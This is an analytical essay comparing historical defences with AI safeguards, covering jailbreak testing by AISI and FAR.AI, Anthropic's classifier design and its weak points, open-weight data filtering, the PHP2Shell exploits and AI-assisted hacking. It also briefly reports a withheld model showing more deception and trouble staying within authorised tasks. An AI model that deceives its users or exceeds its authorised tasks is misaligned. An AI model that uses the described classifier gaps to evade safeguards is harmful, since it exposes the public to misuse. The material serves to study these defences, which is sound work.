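Castles, for example, survived the counterweight trebuchet, a catapult powered by a falling weight. It appeared in the late twelfth century, threw much heavier stones than earlier machines, and spread from the Mediterranean to China. Castle builders responded by making walls about half a metre thicker and rounding some towers. *Collections* concludes that sieges changed only modestly. The castle's survival has no specific date, so this case would never appear in a table like the one above.

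Many Chinese city walls had a thick core of rammed earth, which absorbed cannonballs and did not collapse when the facing broke. Siege guns that could ruin a European castle would have damaged these walls only slowly. A history of walls and gunpowder based on China would therefore mostly describe walls that held.

Leaving out defences that still work can make the estimated lifespan much too short. Suppose three defences fail after 10, 20 and 30 years, while three others are still working after 50. The three that failed lasted 20 years on average, but all six have 210 years of service between them and three failures, or one failure for every 70 years of service.

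Secrecy can bias the dates in the opposite direction. O'Reilly's press release *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (1998) called the 1998 machine the first unclassified hardware of its kind. An intelligence agency that had built one earlier would have had good reason to keep it secret, so DES may have failed against some attackers years before 1997.

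## Tests of AI safeguards against newer models and attackers

Most of the public evidence on how AI safeguards fail comes from professional testers who try to break them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which get past safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Universal jailbreaks matter because a single dangerous answer is of little use to someone building a weapon, who would need reliable help with many steps.

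### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. Experts broke the first system's safeguards in about 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily.

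AISI has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. None of these safeguards could keep out a determined expert altogether, but the time needed to get through had risen a great deal for one system, to seven hours.

The 40-fold rise in attack time over six months came from only two systems, too few to establish a trend. If the time had kept rising at that rate, the next system would have taken an expert about 280 hours to jailbreak. But in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time at about five hours for the better-defended of the latest models. Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that attackers also improve, and his team responded with more sophisticated attacks each time developers strengthened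 their defences.

### Investment and intelligence

AISI's evidence gives little support to some researchers' hope that smarter models would recognise attempts to trick them and refuse. With the security company Gray Swan AI, it ran a public competition to attack AI models, then compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for just under 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better, but the difference was far too small to explain a 40-fold change. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can follow conversations that are too difficult for the weaker classifier guarding it.

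AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them. The weak correlation does not prove this, because some third factor could be responsible. Differences within a single model are better evidence. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Both results came from the same model, so its intelligence cannot explain the gap.

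| Comparison | Better defended | Worse defended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | over 7 hours | 10 minutes | about 40 |
| One model, biological misuse against other subjects | 5 hours | 10 minutes | about 30 |
| Two companies' latest models, biological misuse | 5 hours | 30 minutes | about 10 |

Davies attributes the gap between subjects to the extra training and classifiers that companies have aimed at biological weapons. Part of the gap may exist because developers can block a subject with few innocent uses without annoying many customers, which is much harder with a subject like computer security. Even within one subject, AISI found that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

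Anyone who judges a model by its biological safeguards may therefore overrate it, like someone who judged a suit of armour by its breastplate.

### Results from 2026

In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does much of the searching for jailbreaks, counting only an expert's hours understates the cost of an attack, and money becomes a better measure.

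In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking under the same conditions. Given AISI's record, they could probably be jailbroken too, but at a higher cost.

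FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard that includes only defences at least one developer already uses. If those defences would have protected the two weaker models, the delay in adopting them resembles the delay in replacing SHA-1, a hash function that stayed in use long after its replacement was ready.

A newer model can also have weaker safeguards than its predecessor without being much more capable. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological ability. But when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, whereas the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them.

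SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test, apparently within about a week. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so a user of the finished product would not have noticed that one layer had weakened. This is a good result for layered defences, but it also means that a test of the whole system can miss the loss of a layer.

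Outside misuse research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for AISI in December that AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

### How a classifier works

Much of the improvement in the best-defended systems comes from classifiers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail about its own. Its researchers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the system may discuss. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. The researchers vary these samples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on the results.

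The 2025 version had two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other read the answer as the chatbot wrote it, repeatedly estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and stopped the answer if the estimate rose too high.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a strict prototype of their safeguard. They invited 405 people to find one jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype, like siege armour, was impractical, because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing.

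A later version of the classifiers lost little of this protection in automated tests. Claude blocked 14 per cent of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts without classifiers and more than 95 per cent with them. Machine-written attacks are a limited test, though, because they mostly rework methods the developer already knows.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. For five days nobody got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Four people then succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers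 unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have repaired them.

The 3,700 hours are not comparable with AISI's seven hours because Anthropic added up the time of everyone who took part, including hundreds who made no progress, while AISI timed experts until they succeeded. A safeguard could withstand thousands of hours of attempts by people of varying skill and still be broken by one specialist in a day.

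### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system. Each of the two original classifiers checked mainly one side of the conversation, and further testing showed that attackers could make that side look innocent. The new classifier checks the answer together with the request. It had about half the old system's rate of serious failures but needed 50 per cent more computing.

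The team then reduced the computation needed by checking conversations in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the chatbot already produces as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, so it can run on every conversation. It sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent, to the full classifier, and the system uses a weighted combination of the two scores to determine whether to block the answer.

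False alarms from the probe are tolerable because they only send the conversation to the full classifier, which wastes a little computing but does not itself cause a refusal. The design's weakness is that the full classifier never checks harmful conversations that the probe misses.

The table compares four stages of this work. An attack counts as a serious failure of the safeguards if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

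| System | Computing used, relative to the old pair | Serious failures found | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

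The saving in computing is large and easy to measure. The improvement in stopping attacks is less certain because it is based on so few failures. At the old pair's failure rate, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 serious failures. If failures occur at random, a new system no better than the old one would still have about a 12 per cent chance of producing one or none. The final system's apparent advantage over the two-stage version without a probe could easily be luck.

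The counts of universal jailbreaks show the same trend, but they are also small. Participants in the paid public contest found four against the old pair of classifiers, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. They found one against the single classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the final system in more than 1,700 hours of combined effort. They also failed to find any against the two-stage version without a probe, but a few experts outside the programme succeeded, with substantial effort and automated tools.

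A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions. It normally got 74 per cent right, but only 32 and 49 per cent under two jailbreaks similar to those that had beaten the old classifiers. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The pistol ball that pierced the Augsburg plate similarly lost much of its force. The difference between the two jailbreaks is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage to the answers.

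### What classifiers weigh

A company will leave a classifier off if it uses too much computing or refuses too many harmless requests, so these burdens correspond to the weight of armour. The 2025 classifiers increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7 per cent and its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures of about 1 per cent for the new system's added computing and 0.05 per cent for its refusals, and describes the latter as an 87 per cent drop.

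On those figures, the old system would have wrongly refused an extra 3,800 of every million harmless conversations, and the new one 500. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The 2025 figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so 0.38 per cent is 19 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the old pair refused 0.073 per cent of requests when they measured it alongside the new system. The new system's 0.05 per cent is about a third lower.

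The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are most affected. Most people never ask a chatbot about viruses, so a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent across all conversations could still be a serious nuisance to biologists. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts written by experts, some dangerous and some benign. One Anthropic model's score for answering the benign prompts rose from about 37 per cent to 57 per cent in early November 2026, but it still failed to answer a large share of them properly. Some of the benign prompts are deliberately close to dangerous ones, and the refusals may come from the model's own training as well as from a classifier.

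That jump happened after the model's release, so a launch-day test can be out of date within months, even if the model keeps the same name. In this case the change made the safeguard less of a burden, but a company could also accidentally weaken a safeguard with a similar change.

The fall in the computing that safeguards use has no close parallel in armour. Even the change from munition iron to hardened steel could at best halve a plate's weight. Anthropic cut its classifiers' share of computing by about 96 per cent in a year, and they stopped attacks as well as before or better. The probe also adds the heavy layer only when something looks suspicious, whereas the owner of a removable reinforcing breastplate had to guess in advance whether he would need it.

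### Models that anyone can alter

These gains depend on the developer running the model. AISI reports much less progress with open-weight models. Users can cheaply remove their safeguards, and developers cannot repair a weakness in copies already downloaded. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI found that open-weight models took about as long to break as poorly defended closed models.

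The most promising alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some of them on data with texts about biological threats filtered out. The filtered models resisted hostile retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed after a few dozen steps. Filtering alone would not stop a user who already had the right documents, because the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation.

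A test on biological models was less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The filtered models were worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, but kept most of their ability with other proteins. Filtering worked better in larger models, which also cost more to retrain. But about $80 of computing restored the lost performance even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

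The two results are compatible. The protein models are smaller than the language models, and the retraining used sequences from the same virus families that the researchers had removed. An attacker would need the same data and the skill to use it. Making a working virus would also take much more than better predictions about viral proteins. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) still treats the finding as important, because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's parameters. Undoing the filtering costs $80, which would deter very few people who had the data.

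### CAPTCHAs and DNA orders

Some defences against AI misuse lie outside the models. One of the oldest is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to tell people from software. Early versions asked visitors to read distorted letters. By the end of 2013, Goodfellow and colleagues at Google had a system that read the hardest category of Google's own text puzzles with 99.8 per cent accuracy, which they described in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery*. Google then moved towards picture puzzles and checks on how visitors behave.

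The picture puzzles lasted about a decade. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reports that image-recognition software solved all the puzzles it encountered, compared with 68 to 71 per cent in earlier research. The software needed about as many attempts as people did. The paper also found that Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, so the visible puzzle was only part of the defence.

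Website owners could not simply make the puzzles harder, because any version hard enough to stop software would also have stopped many people, much as weight limited how thick armour could be. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023) reports timings for 1,400 people, who took roughly 9 to 15 seconds to solve distorted text and got 50 to 84 per cent of answers right. Software was already faster and more accurate. Websites kept using CAPTCHAs, partly because even a weak test adds a little cost for someone who wants to open thousands of accounts.

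Screening of DNA orders has held up better. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each request with known dangerous genes. AI design tools threaten this check because they can propose proteins that the software doesn't recognise but that might still do the same harm. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested four screening programs on more than 70,000 computer-redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins.

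Before any update, the programs did not detect the redesigned versions reliably, and some did much worse than others. The researchers warned the suppliers privately and helped them improve the software. Afterwards, the programs detected on average about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. That likelihood is a computer estimate, because nobody made the proteins.

The suppliers of the screening software had an improved defence in service before the researchers published the weakness, which did not happen with any of the historical defences. There were few suppliers, and they could send an update to every company that used their software. Screening also has an advantage over a chatbot's classifier, because a company that rejects a suspicious order usually has the customer's name and delivery address. However, it cannot stop orders placed with a company that does not screen.

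### Small teams and short tests

AISI's best-known comparison comes from one team's attacks on two systems. The team took seven hours to find a jailbreak for the second system, but another team might have found one faster, so seven hours is an upper limit on the time a skilled attacker would need. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak can skip this work until the developer fixes the weakness.

The figures may exaggerate the danger from an unskilled attacker working alone. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model that answers may not pose a real risk, because its answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

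Testers also have much less time than attackers. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, which it did four days before the public release. Attackers can work on a model for as long as it stays in service. AISI sometimes tests models before release, or with different safeguards from those the public gets. AISI does not name the systems it compares in its report, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or check whether a particular product has improved.

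Many failures probably never become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies, although companies can usually fix the ones they learn about. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards, so he has an interest in better reporting but also direct experience of the problem. A criminal with a working jailbreak has even less reason to report it, since a fix would make it useless.

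## Defences in use since AI models became more capable

Before 2025, AI companies justified releasing their models mainly by arguing that the models were too weak to help anyone build a weapon, and so were safe however hard people tried to misuse them. They also trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, but their case for safety did not depend on the refusals.

### Safe because incapable

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. Readers of a safety case are supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

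In the example, the developer relies on an "inability argument". Experts first list the capabilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe. The developer then tests the model and shows that it falls short of every one, so it could not cause the catastrophe even if it tried. The developer aims to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million. No test can measure a chance that small directly, so showing that the model cannot do the task is very useful.

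A model can improve after testing, because users find better prompts and connect it to other software. The example therefore allows for a year of such expected improvement, along with some further training. Once the model has used up the allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. If models improve twice as fast as the developer expected, a one-year allowance runs out after six months.

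An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it isn't capable of serious harm, can fail more abruptly than plate armour. A breastplate slightly too thin to stop a musket ball still stops swords, pistol balls and nearly spent musket balls. An inability argument gives strong assurance while the model clearly fails tests of dangerous capabilities, but very little once it starts to pass them, even though the danger may grow only gradually.

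Developers had been citing low scores on capability tests as evidence of safety, but by about the start of 2025 models were passing these tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored about 79 per cent. Correcting instructions is much easier than growing a pathogen, so the score did not show that the model was dangerous, but developers could no longer cite low scores as evidence of safety. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, predicted that these "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

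### Two companies change their argument

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped relying on the argument that its models were not capable enough to pose a serious biological weapons risk, and released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, or when the company cannot establish that the model is far enough below that level. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them.

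The new protections included the classifiers that Anthropic had tested in public that February, monitoring to catch jailbreaks, and payments to outsiders who found weaknesses. More than 100 security controls guarded the model's parameters against theft. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which slows theft because the parameter files are so large. If a model's parameters filled 1,000 gigabytes, for example, and a thief could take only 10 gigabytes a day without raising an alarm, copying them all would take 100 days.

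Anthropic aimed the ASL-3 restrictions on use narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mainly at universal jailbreaks. It did not try to stop a user from extracting a single well-known fact, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin. It also kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar change two months later. Its High threshold covers models that could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. BGR, a technology news site, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI still placed its o3 model below that level. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke wrote on 18 June that the company expected upcoming models to reach it.

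In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes this as a precaution, taken without "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards included refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). The online post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that this was the first time OpenAI's claim of safety depended on its safeguards.

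The test results were mixed. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the new system answered four out of ten questions correctly on one hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for o3, but did about as well as o3 on some other tests. With so few questions, a system no better than o3 would still get four or more right about one time in twenty, if o3 had a 15 per cent chance on each question.

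Both companies had seen higher scores, and in OpenAI's case experts were worried by what they saw, but neither company had shown that its model could help a novice make a weapon. They dropped the inability argument because they could no longer support it, not because they had found it false. Soldiers also gave up armour that had not clearly failed, but they did so because it was a burden, whereas the inability argument took almost no effort to keep and its replacement took more.

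Anthropic had its replacement ready in time, but was criticised for how it prepared for the next level, ASL-4. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the policy of May 2025 contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Even if the revision released Anthropic from the promise, outsiders still could not check whether the company was preparing the next protections early enough.

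### The race to fix software

Software security depends on a race between attackers and the people who maintain and run the software. To protect against a flaw, someone has to find it, the maintainers have to write a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers privately and keep it secret until a fix is ready, an arrangement called an embargo.

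Releasing the fix starts another race, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026) describes a flaw that the security firm found with Claude's help in nginx, a widely used web server. Calif reported it on 10 March 2026, and the maintainers released a fix on 24 March. The same day, an outside project that watches for such changes noticed what the fix was for.

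AI can increase the danger from a software flaw just by helping attackers write exploits faster. Suppose that each day 5 per cent of the machines still at risk install a fix. If attackers need two weeks to write a working exploit, 49 per cent of the machines are still exposed when they finish. If they need one day, 95 per cent are still exposed, so the same exploit has almost twice as many targets.

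### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Both were "use-after-free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it for other purposes. An attacker who fills that memory with his own data can sometimes make the program run his instructions.

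Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed the bugs in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also indicates that the maintainers had known about the problem for two years. The table shows what happened to the flaws after that. Its later entries draw on Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, the security company Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026), Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

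| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Researchers notice the bugs, but nobody can exploit them |
| August 2026 | Calif finds that attackers could exploit them after all |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempted attack |
| 20 October | A forum user leaks some details |
| 21 October | The maintainers release the fixes |
| 24 October | A researcher publishes evidence of a successful attack on a decoy server |
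| 26 October | The US cyber agency gives federal bodies three days to act |
| 28 October | Cybernews reports a breach of a network linked to the US government |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete PHP2Shell fix |

Installing the fixes was the slowest part. *Reputation Radar #17* cites an estimate by the security company Qualys that operators had patched 199,000 of roughly 156 million PHP installations within 12 hours, or 0.13 per cent. That figure may understate how well protected the web was, since the largest hosting companies received the fixes early and many websites had gone offline as a precaution. Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and whether the fix had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

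Many others had no official fix to install, because the PHP project supports only versions 8.2 and later. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, estimates that about three in four PHP services that reveal their version run 8.1 or older. That share may be too high for PHP as a whole, because careful operators often hide the version. Some operating system suppliers also repair old versions themselves. But an operator on an unsupported version may have to rebuild part of a website before upgrading, which is much more work than installing a patch.

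Attackers moved much faster. The network company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the official announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions. Most of these attempts may have failed. In the second week, the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria knew of no breach caused by the flaws, and the public exploits did not seem to work. But on 28 October, Corvin reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries.

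There had still been no mass break-ins by the end of October. Whittaker credits the early release of fixes and says the flaws were hard to exploit. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, is more critical of the embargo and judges that it broke down at the last moment. The two views are compatible, since the flaws stayed secret for about two months and leaked a day early.

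By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The absence of a disaster does not settle the question, because a well-handled emergency and an exaggerated one would look much the same afterwards. The closures do not settle it either, because operators took the sites down as a precaution, which does not show that anyone had hacked them (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

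### How much of this was AI

Calif worked on the PHP bugs through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. The security company Wiz, which helped investigate the bugs, reported that AI models did much of the work of turning them into a serious threat. Attackers used to have to adapt an exploit to each build of PHP, but Wiz wrote that "With AI this is no longer a barrier."

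Maintainers left the bugs alone in 2024 on an inability argument, that attackers would not be able to exploit them. The argument held for about two years, until a small team with better tools showed that it was wrong. Other old programs probably contain bugs that maintainers have set aside for the same reason. If so, a capability jump could make many of those bugs exploitable at about the same time, even though the programs have not changed.

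AI's part in the attacks is less certain. Amazon could not tell how the attacker of 17 October learned about the flaws. The attacker may have stolen the details, heard about them from someone inside the embargo, or found them independently, with or without AI. A decoy server records what an attacker sent, but this traffic rarely shows who or what wrote it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributes a wider increase in attacks to people using AI. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would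 have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

An agency that investigates many attacks is well placed to notice such a rise, but it sees only the attacks that someone detects and reports. The most skilful attacks are the most likely to be missed, so good practice may stop a smaller share of all attacks than the agency's experience suggests.

It concludes that familiar defences, such as installing updates promptly, mostly still work against attackers who use AI, but that many organisations do not follow good practice. The number of attempts therefore matters, much as the number of muskets did against cavalry. An attacker who can try a thousand networks with the effort that ten once took will find more of the poorly protected ones, even if each attempt is no better than before.

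### Proofs that cover every input

AI can also help defenders remove whole classes of flaw before anyone exploits them, through formal verification. This method proves mathematically that a program behaves correctly on every input of a stated kind, and another program checks each step of the proof. Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs and looks for failures, but it cannot cover every possible input. An eight-byte input has 2^64 possible values, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to test them all.

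Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the project.

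If a proof shows that a property holds for every input, even a more capable AI model cannot find an input that breaks it. The model has to attack something the proof leaves out. Armour and ciphers, by contrast, can fail as attackers' tools improve. A more powerful gun can defeat a breastplate that stopped weaker ones, and cheaper computing eventually made DES keys easy to find.

A proof covers only the properties and conditions it states. One of the results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. A program free of memory errors can still give a customer's records to the wrong person because its designers forgot to require a password, so people still have to decide which properties are worth proving.

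The PHP flaws were memory errors, so proofs of this kind could in principle rule out similar ones. But PHP as a whole is much larger than a typical library, and people would still be running old versions on their servers after someone had verified a new one. Replacement time includes both producing a better defence and installing it. AI has greatly reduced the work of producing one, but has done less to shorten the time people take to install it.

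### A new attack on lattice cryptography

Cryptographers are already replacing many of the codes that protect internet traffic, because a sufficiently large quantum computer could break them. Several of the replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds it appears to be extremely hard without a convenient description of the grid, which only the owner of the secret key has.

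On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on this kind of cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) reports that three of them support the security of some lattice systems and the fourth describes a new attack. The fourth paper's main result is a quantum algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time and solves certain problems on structured lattices, whose repeating patterns keep keys short.

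The work required by a quasi-polynomial attack grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than designers would like. Suppose, as an illustration, that an attack on a problem of size n takes n^(log₂ n) steps. Doubling n from 512 to 1,024 raises the work from 2^81 to 2^100 steps, a factor of about half a million. If the attack took 2^n steps, the same doubling would multiply the work by 2^512. Larger keys therefore add much less protection against a quasi-polynomial attack than against an exponential one.

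In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for agreeing on secret keys and for digital signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. NIST announced on 3 December that it remained confident in both standards.

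There is still good reason to recommend the system, because the new attack on related systems does not break the standards, while a large quantum computer would break the older codes outright. Waiting is also risky, since an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them when a suitable machine exists. Web browsers often reduce the risk of changing by combining an older method with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both.

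That week US officials also urged a faster switch because of other, still unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency described the discoveries as separate from Anthropic's work. The officials' warning is therefore not evidence of what Claude had done to encryption.

Unlike PHP, lattice cryptography has had no reported attack on a working system. The new results have machine-checked proofs, but experts have had to judge how far they apply to the standards. SHA-1 spent 12 years at a similar stage, but people are now using AI models to work on the mathematics too, so it would be unsafe to assume the same interval for lattices.

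### Models that companies hold back

A company that doubts its safeguards can decline to release the model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

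In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse by users improved. Better filters might stop a criminal from using a model to write exploits, but they would do much less to stop a model from deceiving the person it is working for, which was the reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra.

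The decisions are documented, but the evidence behind them comes mostly from the companies. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether the companies also had commercial reasons. Both gave up at least some sales, which makes their stated concerns more believable. OpenAI's delay was short, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

When a developer withholds a model, something like the inability argument applies again, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. This protection lasts only until someone else offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Withholding a model also keeps it from defenders. Patch the Planet, a compromise between releasing a model and withholding it, let researchers find the PHP flaws before most attackers did. However, limited access can leak, as the illicit resale reported by the British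 agency shows.

An unreleased model can also change the threat that everyone else faces. Anthropic's lattice results came from an internal model that the public could not use, and within days cryptographers and government agencies had to assess the new attack it had found.

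## Which conditions of the armour case apply to AI safeguards

A capability jump can help attackers and defenders at the same time, as the lattice results did, and the outcome depends on which side gains more. Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending.

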